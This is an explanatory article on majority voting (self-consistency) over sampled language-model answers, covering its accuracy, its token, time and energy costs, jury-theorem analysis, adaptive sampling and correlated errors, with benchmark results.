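# Self-consistency and majority voting in language models: accuracy, and the cost in tokens, time and energy

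## What it means to sample several answers and vote

A language model is a computer program that answers a question by continuing the text. The process usually involves some randomness, so the model can give different answers to the same question. In majority voting, software asks the model the question several times and returns the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to step-by-step reasoning and called it self-consistency. The method needs no extra training or second model, but it takes more computing because the model writes several answers instead of one. Whether the extra computing adds to the price, the waiting time or the electricity use depends largely on how the hardware generates those answers.

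### How a model writes, and why its answers differ

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, divide the process into two phases. First the model takes in the whole prompt (the question plus any instructions) at once. Then it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. For example, it writes "cats", then "are", then "playful", then the full stop. A chip therefore ordinarily cannot start on the hundredth token of an answer before the ninety-ninth exists, even if it has spare capacity. But it can work on the hundredth token of several separate answers at the same time.

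At each step the model gives every token $y$ in its vocabulary a score $u_y$, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\Pr(y) = \frac{\exp(u_y/T)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(u_{y'}/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. If two candidate tokens have scores that differ by 1, the higher-scored token has a 73% chance of being chosen at $T=1$, 88% at $T=0.5$ and 62% at $T=2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the model always picks the top token, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so there is no point in voting over its results. Raising the temperature makes the answers more varied, though Xiao and Zhu warn that their average quality may fall. Many systems also sample only from the $k$ most probable tokens (top-k) or from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to $p$ (top-p). For PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, Wang and colleagues used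 a temperature of 0.7 and the 40 most probable tokens.

A sample is one complete answer written with some randomness, and $N$ is the number of samples for one question. A sample usually includes a chain of reasoning, the intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer. Xiao and Zhu's example asks for the price of three pairs of shoes at \$40 each and two shirts at \$20 each, with a 10% discount. The model writes that the shoes cost \$120, the shirts \$40, the total \$160 and the discount \$16, before giving the final answer of \$144.

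When a model writes out its reasoning, random sampling can produce different routes through the arithmetic that still end at the same number. Wang and colleagues saw a sign of this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Voting over forty samples raised one model's accuracy from 17.1% to 27.7% when it reasoned in full sentences, but only from 5.0% to 6.5% when it was prompted to write bare equations. They attributed the smaller gain to the equations being short, which leaves less room for variety, although the model's accuracy with equations was also much lower to begin with.

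### One question, five samples

Another of their problems shows the whole procedure. Henry cycles 60 miles and stops twice, once after 20 miles and once 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? The right answer is 25 miles. PaLM-540B, decoding greedily, subtracted 20 from 60, left out the second stop and answered 40. Two samples from the same model both reached 25 by different reasoning. The table below lists those two samples first, followed by three made-up examples with mistakes a pupil might make.

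| Sample | Reasoning in short | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 − 20 − 15 | 25 |
| 2 | Second stop at mile 45; 45 − 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 60 − 20, second stop forgotten | 40 |
| 4 | Second stop at mile 45, first stop forgotten | 45 |
| 5 | 20 + 15 | 35 |

The software next has to find the final answer in each text. Wang and colleagues ended every worked example in their prompts with "The answer is" and the answer, so that the model would do the same and a simple parser could take the number that followed. Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026), in *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, look for the answer after a requested marker, in a boxed expression, in an explicit statement of the answer, and at the end of the text. They then put the numbers into a common form, so that 25 and 25.0 land in the same group. When a sample contains no readable answer, they still count it in the vote as a failure, and they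 mark the question wrong if failure wins. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) leaves such samples out of the vote.

Then comes the count. With $a_i$ for the final answer of sample $i$, the vote returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a],$$

which means the answer $a$ that the largest number of samples share. For Henry, 25 has two votes and 40, 45 and 35 have one each, so the software returns 25. Two out of five is less than half. In this field "majority vote" normally means the most frequent answer, whatever its share, and an answer with more than half of the votes has a strict majority. Henry's vote came out right because the three wrong samples went wrong in different ways. If all three had forgotten the second stop, 40 would have won by three to two, so the result depends on how the errors scatter as well as on how often the model is right.

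The count uses only the final answers, not the reasoning. Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to samples to which the model assigned a higher probability, but with PaLM-540B on GSM8K this got 74.1%, against 74.4% for the plain count. The model had given its right and wrong solutions nearly the same probability, so the weights did little to distinguish them.

Majority voting needs a rule for choosing between tied answers. Kashaniyan and Jannesari return whichever tied answer came first, so a vote between two samples always returns the first answer. On 500 GSM8K problems, two small models scored the same with two samples as with one: Microsoft's Phi-3-mini got 81.4% and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B got 51.4%. Choosing at random between tied answers doesn't make two samples more accurate than one on average either. It takes at least three samples to outvote the first answer. Ties become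 rarer as the number of samples $N$ grows (for the Qwen model, they fell from 63% of questions at two samples to 18.2% at eight), and the choice of tie rule changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) notes that a plain majority vote works only where a question has a single closed-form answer, such as a number. Two essays will almost never match word for word. Computer programs can still be compared by running them all on the same inputs and grouping those that produce the same outputs.

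### Best-of-N and pass@k

Best-of-N is an alternative to voting that scores each sample and returns the one with the highest score. The score may come from a second model trained to judge reasoning, from automatic tests, or from the probability the first model assigned to its own text. Xiao and Zhu compare the method to a teacher who marks the working of $N$ students and takes the best paper. With a good scorer, it can pick the one correct sample out of five when the other four agree on a mistake, which a vote cannot do, but a poor scorer can pass over a correct answer that most of the samples share.

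Pass@k measures something else, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it for Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote programs, and counted a program as correct if it passed a set of tests. They estimate pass@k for one problem by drawing $n$ samples, counting the $c$ correct ones and working out how often a random handful of $k$ would contain at least one of them:

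$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Henry's question has $n=5$ and $c=2$. Pass@1 is 0.4, pass@2 is 0.7, pass@3 is 0.9, and pass@4 and pass@5 are both 1, because only three samples are wrong. Pass@k is the accuracy of a chooser that already knows the right answer, so it is an upper limit for every method that picks among the same $k$ samples, including voting.

The answer chosen from several samples can be correct much less often than at least one of the samples is. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with a single sample. When Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples and kept the one whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, it solved 44.5%. At least one of the 100 was correct for 77.5% of the problems. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a Qwen model answered trivia questions 32 times each. Best-of-N scored 77.8% and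 the vote 77.1%, while at least one answer was correct for 87.9% of the questions (pass@32). On a second set of questions, the vote scored 49.2% and best-of-N 45.8%, so neither method is reliably better.

*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) reports that, on 500 questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, majority voting scores below pass@32, the share of questions where at least one of 32 answers is correct, by 22.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.8 points for Qwen3-4B. These gaps probably overstate how much a better way of choosing among the answers could gain, because MMLU questions have four options and a model may pick the right letter at least once in 32 tries without sound reasoning.

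In practice, the choice between best-of-N and voting depends on whether there is a reliable checker that takes little compute. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew up to thousands of samples per problem and found that the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept rising, while the accuracy of majority voting and learned scorers levelled off beyond several hundred samples. Where tests or a proof checker can recognise a correct sample, best-of-N solves every problem that has one, so its accuracy equals pass@k, while voting would miss some of those problems. In this way, one model's share of solved software issues rose from 15.9% to 56% with 250 samples. Voting suits questions that have a short answer and no checker. Neither method helps with a question that the model never gets right, because a method that chooses among samples can recover only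 what some sample contains, as *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) states in a formal lemma.

### Tokens, time and energy

The token cost of a vote is the prompt plus the sum of all the output lengths. With $P$ tokens in the prompt and $L_i$ in sample $i$,

$$\text{tokens} = P + \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i.$$

Suppose Henry's question takes 60 tokens and the five samples take 80, 90, 60, 70 and 100. The total is 460 tokens, compared with 140 for one answer of average length. The 460 counts the prompt once, which is appropriate if the software stores the processed prompt and reuses it for every sample. Otherwise, five separate requests process the prompt five times, and the total is 700. Kashaniyan and Jannesari count the prompt once per sample, while Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, count only the output. Running the samples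 in parallel doesn't reduce the number of output tokens.

Latency is the time from sending the question to receiving the final answer. If the samples run one after another, their times add up. If they run together in a batch, the latency is about the time of the longest one, unless the software stops before the slowest sample finishes. At 50 tokens per second, ignoring the short time needed to read the prompt, Henry's five samples take 8 seconds in sequence and 2 seconds together, compared with 1.6 seconds for one average answer. Because an average hides the slow cases, engineers often report P95 latency, the time that 95% of questions stay under.

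A batch can take slightly longer than its longest answer would take alone, because each step can take the chip a little longer than a step for one sample. Huang and colleagues describe latency as growing modestly with $N$. Kashaniyan and Jannesari timed batches on data-centre GPUs. Going from one sample to eight raised the average time from 5.06 to 8.91 seconds for Phi-3-mini and from 5.26 to 7.64 seconds for the Qwen model, which ran on a newer chip.

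Energy is power multiplied by time, and a joule is one watt for one second. When a small model in *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?* (2026) wrote an 88-token answer, the device drew 6.40 watts for 8.31 seconds, or about 53 joules. When power fluctuates, energy is calculated by adding up the power over short intervals, as *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* (2026) does for a GPU board. These figures exclude the rest of the machine and the losses between the wall socket and the chip.

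Running samples together changes both the power and the time. If Henry's chip draws 150 watts with one sample and 200 watts with five (round numbers, for illustration), the five use 1,200 joules when run one after another and 400 when run together. Power rises by a third but time falls to a quarter, because a chip running a single sample leaves much of its capacity idle while still drawing power.

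None of this makes a single answer faster. Henry's vote arrives after 2 seconds, compared with 1.6 for an average sample, but the extra 0.4 seconds improve accuracy. In Kashaniyan and Jannesari's tests, eight samples raised Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 81.4% to 89.8% and the Qwen model's from 51.4% to 69.8%, and took under four seconds longer in each case. Voting may also give the user an equally good answer sooner, if it makes up for the accuracy lost by using a smaller model, or one that reasons more briefly, to finish each sample faster. Xiao and Zhu write that a small model with more computing per question can often beat a much larger one that has to answer at once. This does not always work. The Qwen model's eight-sample vote was still well below the 81.4% that Phi-3-mini reached on the same problems with one sample.

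The number of samples worth drawing depends on what is in short supply. In practice, that may be tokens, the user's waiting time, energy in a data centre, power on a phone, or reliability over a million consecutive steps. Generating the samples in a batch saves waiting time and usually energy, but not output tokens, so a number that suits one case can be wasteful in another.

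## When a vote beats a single answer, and when it makes things worse

A vote over several samples is more accurate than a single answer when the model's most common answer to the question is correct. When its most common answer is wrong, adding samples eventually makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

### Two possible answers

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about juries. In its modern form, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), one of two verdicts is correct, and each juror picks it with the same probability, which is greater than one half. The jurors are also independent, so one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows (through odd sizes, which avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 1.

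Samples from a language model can take the place of jurors. With an odd number $N$ of samples, the majority is right when at least $(N+1)/2$ of them are. A particular set of $k$ right samples and $N-k$ wrong ones has probability $p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$, and there are $\binom{N}{k}$ such sets, so the accuracy of the vote is

$$A_N = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

If each sample is independently right with probability $p = 0.6$, three samples are all right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.36 \times 0.4 = 0.432$, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. This rises to 0.683 with five samples and 0.753 with eleven. For the same $p$, *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) reports 0.926 for 51 voters and 0.979 for 101.

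The gains shrink because two more samples can change the result only if a single vote decided it before. With $N = 2m+1$, the two newcomers rescue the vote if the right answer was one behind and both are right, and they spoil it if the right answer was one ahead and both are wrong. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives

$$A_{N+2} - A_N = \binom{N}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^{m+1}\,(2p-1).$$

When each sample is right with probability $p = 0.6$, going from one sample to three adds 4.8 percentage points to the accuracy of a majority vote, going from three to five adds 3.5, and going from nine to eleven adds 2.0, although each extra pair uses about the same number of tokens. The sign of the change depends only on $2p-1$, so voting lowers accuracy when $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.4$, accuracy falls to 0.352 with three samples, 0.317 with five and 0.247 with eleven. At one half, voting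 doesn't change accuracy, and close to one half each added vote changes it very little. List and Goodin find that 1,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time reach an accuracy of only 0.737.

### Many possible answers

Most questions that suit voting have more than two possible answers, so the correct one can win with far less than half the votes. List and Goodin, writing about elections, extended the two-answer result to this case. They proved that if each voter is more likely to choose the right option than any single wrong one, the right option is the most likely to win, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as voters are added.

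Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.40 and each of six wrong answers with probability 0.10. With three samples, at least two are right 35.2% of the time. Another 36% of the time, all three differ and one is right. Breaking these ties at random picks the right answer a third of the time, which adds 12 percentage points. The vote is right 47.2% of the time with three samples and 59.6% with five. If the wrong samples always agreed with one another, the three-sample vote would be right only 35.2% of the time, compared with 40% for a single answer.

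If one wrong answer has a probability of 0.45, the right answer 0.40 and a third answer 0.15, the accuracy of the vote eventually falls towards zero as samples are added, but the fall is slow. With three samples the vote is right about 41% of the time, slightly better than the 40% for a single sample, because the third answer wins less often. With 100 samples the vote is right about 29% of the time, and with 1,000 about 4%. A test with only a few samples would not reveal the problem.

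List and Goodin tabulated several cases. They count only outright wins, so a tie is a failure.

| Chance of right answer | Chances of wrong answers | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.753 | 0.926 | 0.979 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.527 | 0.557 | 0.580 |
| 0.50 | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.664 | 0.937 | 0.987 |
| 0.35 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.506 | 0.883 | 0.974 |
| 0.34 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.268 | 0.338 | 0.358 |

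A group of 101 voters who are each right 35% of the time does nearly as well as a group of 101 who are each right 60% of the time, because the weaker voters' mistakes are spread over four wrong answers. The vote's accuracy depends on how far the correct answer leads the most common wrong one.

### Proof that the vote converges to the most likely answer

As $N$ grows, the vote returns the model's most likely final answer, whether or not it is correct. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) gives a short proof. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the most likely answer, $a^*$, and $p_2$ the probability of the runner-up. The proof requires the gap $\delta = p_1 - p_2$ to be greater than zero.

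Pick any rival answer $b$. Score each sample $+1$ if it says $a^*$, $-1$ if it says $b$ and $0$ otherwise. The scores are independent, lie between $-1$ and $1$, and have an expected value of at least $\delta$. The rival can draw level or overtake only if the scores add up to zero or less, so that their average falls short of its expected value by at least $\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such an average can stray, makes the probability of that at most $e^{-N\delta^2/2}$. With $K$ possible answers there are $K-1$ rivals, so

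$$\Pr(\text{vote} \neq a^*) \le (K-1)\,e^{-N\delta^2/2},$$

and the right-hand side goes to zero as $N$ grows. Nothing in the argument depends on which answer is correct. *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification* (2023) reaches the same conclusion in terms of the error rate, which tends to 0 if the right answer is likelier than every rival and to 1 if any rival is likelier.

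The gap also determines how many samples are needed. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's Minerva model, estimates that finding the most likely answer with 95% confidence takes at most about $4/(p_1-p_2)^2$ samples. That is 44 samples for a gap of 0.3 and 400 for a gap of 0.1. In the two-answer case above, the gap of 0.2 gives an estimate of about 100 samples, which is consistent with the 0.979 that 101 voters reached.

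The rule also affects how to generate the samples. Higher temperatures or varied prompts spread the answers out, which helps best-of-N with a good checker. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that, with many samples, a vote gains nothing from such a change unless it makes the correct answer the most common one, and may become less accurate if the correct answer drops in rank.

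### From one question to a benchmark

As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the correct answer is the model's most likely one. Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, call these questions "aligned" and the rest "misaligned" (the terms do not refer to the model's values). Voting therefore levels off, while pass@k keeps rising because, given enough samples, it counts every question on which the model has any chance of being right.

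As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of a majority vote can fall below that of a single sample. Suppose a benchmark has two-option questions, and the model is right 60% of the time on each question in one half and 45% of the time on each question in the other. One sample scores 52.5%. Eleven samples score 56.0%, because accuracy rises to 75.3% on the first half and falls only to 36.7% on the second. The score is about 57% at 101 samples and about 52% at 301, and it approaches 50% as more are added. A test that stopped at 100 samples would therefore show voting ahead of a single sample throughout.

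On real benchmarks, adding votes sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. *Best-of-∞* (2025) ran OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B on four benchmarks and found that accuracy generally rose toward its estimated limit as the number of samples grew. Feng and colleagues found steady improvement on questions with free-form answers, but on multiple-choice questions the error often fell and then rose again. They suspect that free-form mistakes scatter over many values, while multiple-choice mistakes concentrate on a few tempting options, so a wrong answer is more often the most common one.

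### Why the error falls as a power law

For a single aligned question, the error of the vote shrinks exponentially. Feng and colleagues sharpen the bound in the proof above to approximately

$$\text{error} \le e^{-mN}, \qquad m = (\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2})^2,$$

and call $m$ the margin. With the right answer at 0.40 and the nearest rival at 0.10, $m$ is 0.1 and every seven further samples halve the bound. With the rival at 0.35, $m$ is about 0.0017 and halving the bound takes some 415 samples. They checked the formula by drawing 100 samples per question from Llama and Qwen models on exam, mathematics and science benchmarks. The margin predicted the speed at which the error fell, with correlations between 0.86 and 1.00 in the four pairings they plot.

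A benchmark mixes questions with all sorts of margins, and its error is the average of these exponentials. After $N$ samples, questions with a margin well above $1/N$ are as good as settled. Those with a margin below $1/N$ are still close to a coin toss, so the remaining error is roughly proportional to their share. For a close question the margin is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between the top two answers, and a margin below $1/N$ therefore means a gap below some multiple of $1/\sqrt{N}$. If small gaps are about equally common at every size, the share of unsettled questions is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The same result comes from the integral

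$$\int_0^{\infty} e^{-mN}\, m^{-1/2}\, dm = \sqrt{\pi/N},$$

where $m^{-1/2}$ is the density of margins near zero that evenly spread gaps produce.

An error proportional to a fixed power of $N$ follows a power law. With a power of $-1/2$, halving the error takes four times as many samples, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. The error here is only the distance from the limit, since misaligned questions stay wrong however many samples the system draws. The power also varies between benchmarks. Feng and colleagues show that a benchmark with fewer close questions improves faster, though still by a power law. In their measurements, the power law fit aligned questions very well and misaligned ones less closely.

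### Spending samples on the close questions

Uniform sampling wastes most of its effort on questions that were settled after a few answers. If a system knew every margin in advance, it could do much better. Feng and colleagues derive the best split of a fixed budget: a question with margin $m$ should get

$$N_m = \frac{\ln m - \ln \lambda}{m}$$

samples, or none if $m$ is below the cutoff $\lambda$, which depends on the budget. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a question with a margin of 0.9 gets 5 samples, one at 0.1 gets 23 and one at 0.02 gets 35. A question at 0.005 gets none, because its samples would do more good elsewhere. (In practice it would still need one sample to have an answer at all.) The error then falls roughly as $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$.

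The margins aren't known beforehand, but the votes so far give some indication of them. Suppose the two leading answers stand at 5 votes to 1 on one question and 5 to 4 on another. If neither leader is favored at the start, Bayes' rule gives a 6% probability that the trailing answer is really the one the model is more likely to give on the first question, and 38% on the second, so the next sample should go to the second. Adaptive-consistency, a method from 2023, uses this probability to decide when to stop sampling a question. Other rules stop once one answer leads by a fixed number of votes.

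Feng and colleagues propose Blend-ASC, which spreads one budget over a set of questions. At each step it ranks the questions by this probability and by a stricter confidence score, which is too pessimistic with few samples but provably efficient with many. It then samples the question with the lowest combined rank. The weight shifts steadily from the first ranking to the second as the budget runs down, and a question drops out once it has received more than 16 times the average number of samples. The method has no thresholds to tune.

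Feng and colleagues measured how many samples per question Blend-ASC needed, on average, to match the error of 64 uniform samples. At a temperature of 0.8, it needed 6 to 26 samples across six pairings of model and benchmark, an average 6.8-fold reduction. At a temperature of 1.0, the average reduction was 3.1-fold, and Blend-ASC needed 49 samples in the worst pairing, a small Llama model on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Compared with 128 uniform samples, the average reductions were 6.9-fold at 0.8 and 4.0-fold at 1.0.

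These savings come from simulations that redraw answers from a store of 100 per question, and they cover only aligned questions. In use, a system cannot tell which questions are aligned, so it will also draw extra samples on close questions where a wrong answer leads. A single user also waits longer, because each decision depends on earlier samples and the question cannot run as one batch from the start. A system handling thousands of questions can still keep its chips busy with the others.

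Two related methods get their information differently. *PETS*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, uses a warm-up stage to learn about the questions before it divides the budget. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) needs fewer chains of reasoning because it reads the model's probabilities for all the candidate answers at the end of each chain, not just the answer the model wrote. This works only with a fixed list of candidates and access to the probabilities. Like every method in this family, it finds the model's most consistent answer faster but doesn't make that answer more likely to be correct.

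### Failures that all the samples share

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that jurors err independently, but real jurors hear the same witnesses and may share the same prejudices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that secret ballots do not remove the problem, because a common cause can mislead voters who never influence one another. Samples from one model also have a great deal in common, including the training data, the weights and the wording of the prompt.

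A simple model shows what this does to a vote. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, suppose that a single sample fails with probability $\varepsilon$. With probability $\rho$ all $N$ samples copy one draw, so they are right or wrong together. Otherwise they are independent. The vote then fails with probability

$$E_N = \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\,\Pr(\text{most of } N \text{ independent samples are wrong}).$$

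The second term goes to zero as $N$ grows if $\varepsilon$ is below one half. The first does not depend on $N$, so the error cannot fall below $\rho\varepsilon$. With a failure rate of 0.2 and 30% of it common to all samples, the error cannot fall below $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$. A single sample is wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote of three 13.3%, of five 10.1% and of eleven 6.8%. Adding more samples after the eleventh can lower the error by less than one percentage point in total.

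The misaligned questions account for this floor. Samples for any one question are independent, and errors look correlated only across a set of questions, because the model finds some questions much harder than others. The floor is the share of questions on which most samples are wrong, at least when the wrong samples agree with one another. If they give different answers, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes.

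So the correlation alone does not determine the floor, as Anchan and Sen stress. Suppose the failure rate is still 0.2 and the correlation 0.3, but the model fails about 4% of the time on 65% of the questions and about half the time on the other 35%. If the failure rate on the hard questions is just under one half, a large enough vote between two options gets every question right. If it is just over one half, the vote gets all the hard questions wrong, and its error rises to 35%, compared with 20% for a single sample. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, and the correlation is practically the same. To predict the benefit of voting, one should therefore look at the failure rate on each question.

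Political scientists studied correlated votes long before language models existed. Krishna Ladha's 1992 paper on the jury theorem and free speech described the dependence between voters by their pairwise correlations, and research including his later work showed that majorities do better when voters are more independent. Kaniovski (2008) proved that positive correlation lowers a jury's competence, and that enlarging such a jury can hurt until it passes a certain size.

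A common measure of the loss is the effective number of independent voters, $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between voters. This number can never exceed $1/\rho$. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones. The formula describes how much the vote share varies, but not whether the winning answer is correct.

Anchan and Sen proved that, for the same number of tokens, a large vote is more accurate than one long chain of reasoning if the vote's error floor is below the error at which the long chain levels off.

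### How often models repeat their mistakes

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured the correlation most directly, in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi*. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions that call for an order-of-magnitude estimate, and averaged the answers on a logarithmic scale instead of voting. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, which makes thirty answers worth about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers cut the error by a median of 1.7%. The cut would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had scattered evenly around the true value.

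Fortuna and Bertalanič's data also confirm that samples drawn with the same prompt are independent. After they subtracted from each answer's error the average error on the same question in the same run, the correlation between two answers was close to zero, from −0.010 to +0.032 across the models. (When they subtracted only the question's average, the correlation reached 0.65 in one model, because some models' runs used different versions of the prompt.) Each model's answers were centred on the wrong number. Such estimates are hard to improve by aggregation because they depend more on knowledge than on reasoning steps that can go wrong by chance. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and ran with their thinking modes off, so the 0.906 figure should not be applied to arithmetic problems, where Wang and colleagues saw large gains from voting.

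On multiple-choice questions, a large majority of samples can agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 people who drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and 48% of those confident majorities were wrong. For 28% of the questions, every run that covered them ended in a confident wrong answer. Some of these errors may come from the benchmark, since a few answer keys look ambiguous or mistaken. The prompts also didn't ask gpt-4.1 to reason step by step. When gpt-4.1-mini was asked to do so, the share of its confident majorities that were wrong fell from 39% to 28%.

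Newer models can also agree on wrong answers. In a smaller check with ten samples on each of 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of them, and 36% of those majorities were wrong. Some of the agreement also seems to depend on an option's letter rather than its content. After Ding shuffled the options, gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer kept the same content for only 35% of questions.

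Wrong answers often win the vote by a wide margin, so drawing more samples may not correct them. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) examined votes over multi-step plans for using software tools. With GPT-4o-mini, the best correct plan came within two votes of the winner in only one of the 18 votes that a wrong plan won. With Qwen3.5-9B, a second run of the same sampling method chose the same wrong plan on 24 of 25 tasks. Repeating the vote to check an answer would therefore mostly repeat the mistake.

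Different models often share the same weak spots, so a vote among them may not correct their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. When models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. Weaker models' votes also counted as much as the strongest model's, which can lower a mixed vote's accuracy even without shared errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a lower correlation between different models (0.591) than within one model (0.906). Mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with teams drawn from each model alone, but none of the 4,928 mixtures they tested was significantly better than the best single-model team.

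A small vote often changes accuracy too little to notice. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested votes of three calls on legal documents. When the three requests were identical, accuracy on 30 targets changed by −0.40 to +0.41 percentage points across four models. When the requests were prepared differently, accuracy rose by 0.19 to 1.11 points on the same targets, but one model lost 1.02 points on 93 others. Voting corrected some wrong answers and overruled some right ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

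## The 2022 experiment with 40 answers per question, and what newer models gain

In 2022, a vote over 40 answers raised one large model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 17.9 percentage points. Strong models from 2025 gain one or two points on easy benchmarks, where they make few mistakes for a vote to correct. On harder questions, voting can still add more than ten points.

### The original experiment

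Wang and colleagues tested UL2 (20 billion parameters), LaMDA (137 billion), GPT-3 (175 billion, in two versions) and PaLM (540 billion). Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. Each prompt contained a few worked examples, eight of them for arithmetic. The baseline was one greedy answer to the same prompt. For the vote, they sampled 40 answers per question. They repeated this ten times and averaged the scores, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points. PaLM's results were as follows.

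| Benchmark | Questions | One greedy answer | Vote of 40 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice algebra | 35.8% | 48.3% | 12.5 |
| SVAMP | Short arithmetic word problems | 79.0% | 86.6% | 7.6 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that need several facts | 75.3% | 81.6% | 6.3 |
| MultiArith | Arithmetic in several steps | 94.7% | 99.3% | 4.6 |
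| ARC-challenge | School science | 85.2% | 88.7% | 3.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge, multiple choice | 79.0% | 80.7% | 1.7 |

Without voting, PaLM got 21% of answers wrong on both SVAMP and CommonsenseQA. Voting removed 36% of the errors on SVAMP but only 8% on CommonsenseQA, probably because wrong answers vary more in arithmetic than in multiple-choice questions.

The gain also depended on the model. On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of the newer version of GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%, but that of the much smaller UL2 only from 4.1% to 7.3%. When the task was to join the last letters of four words, UL2 got none right with or without voting, and LaMDA's accuracy stayed at 8.2%.

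A single random sample is often less accurate than a greedy answer, so a vote first has to make up that loss. On AQuA, UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding and 19.7% with one sample. The vote reached 24.9% with five samples, 25.3% with ten and 26.9% with forty. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten samples, which they say brings most of the gain in most cases. That holds on AQuA, where ten samples brought 5.6 of the 7.2 points between one sample and forty. On MultiArith, UL2 went from 9.5% to 12.3% with ten samples and to 15.0% with forty, so about half of the gain came after the tenth sample. (The scores for one to ten samples varied by a point or two between runs.)

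Random sampling worked better than varying the prompt. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the worked examples 40 times and took a vote over the greedy answers, LaMDA's score on GSM8K rose from 17.1% to 19.2%. Voting over 40 random samples raised it to 27.7%. Voting also helped when the prompt was poor. With wrong numbers in the worked examples, LaMDA's greedy score fell to 14.9%, but the vote still reached 23.4%. PaLM's largest gain, 26.2 points from a greedy score of 43.0%, came when the prompt had no worked examples.

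### Small gains on easy benchmarks

Loo (2025), in *Reevaluating Self-Consistency Scaling in Multi-Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 models, using 3 to 20 samples per question. With 20 samples, the small Flash-Lite model gained 1.6 points on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.4 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 98% to 99.2% with three samples and 99.6% with fifteen. Token use grew almost in proportion to the number of samples.

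Loo used only 250 questions for the smaller model, so 0.4 points is one question and 1.6 points is four. Loo also had a model read the samples and choose the most consistent answer, instead of counting answers. Loo attributes the levelling-off to overlap between the samples' reasoning, but also raises a simpler explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, that the questions may have been too easy. Only two points were left to gain, and using fifteen samples gained 1.6 of them.

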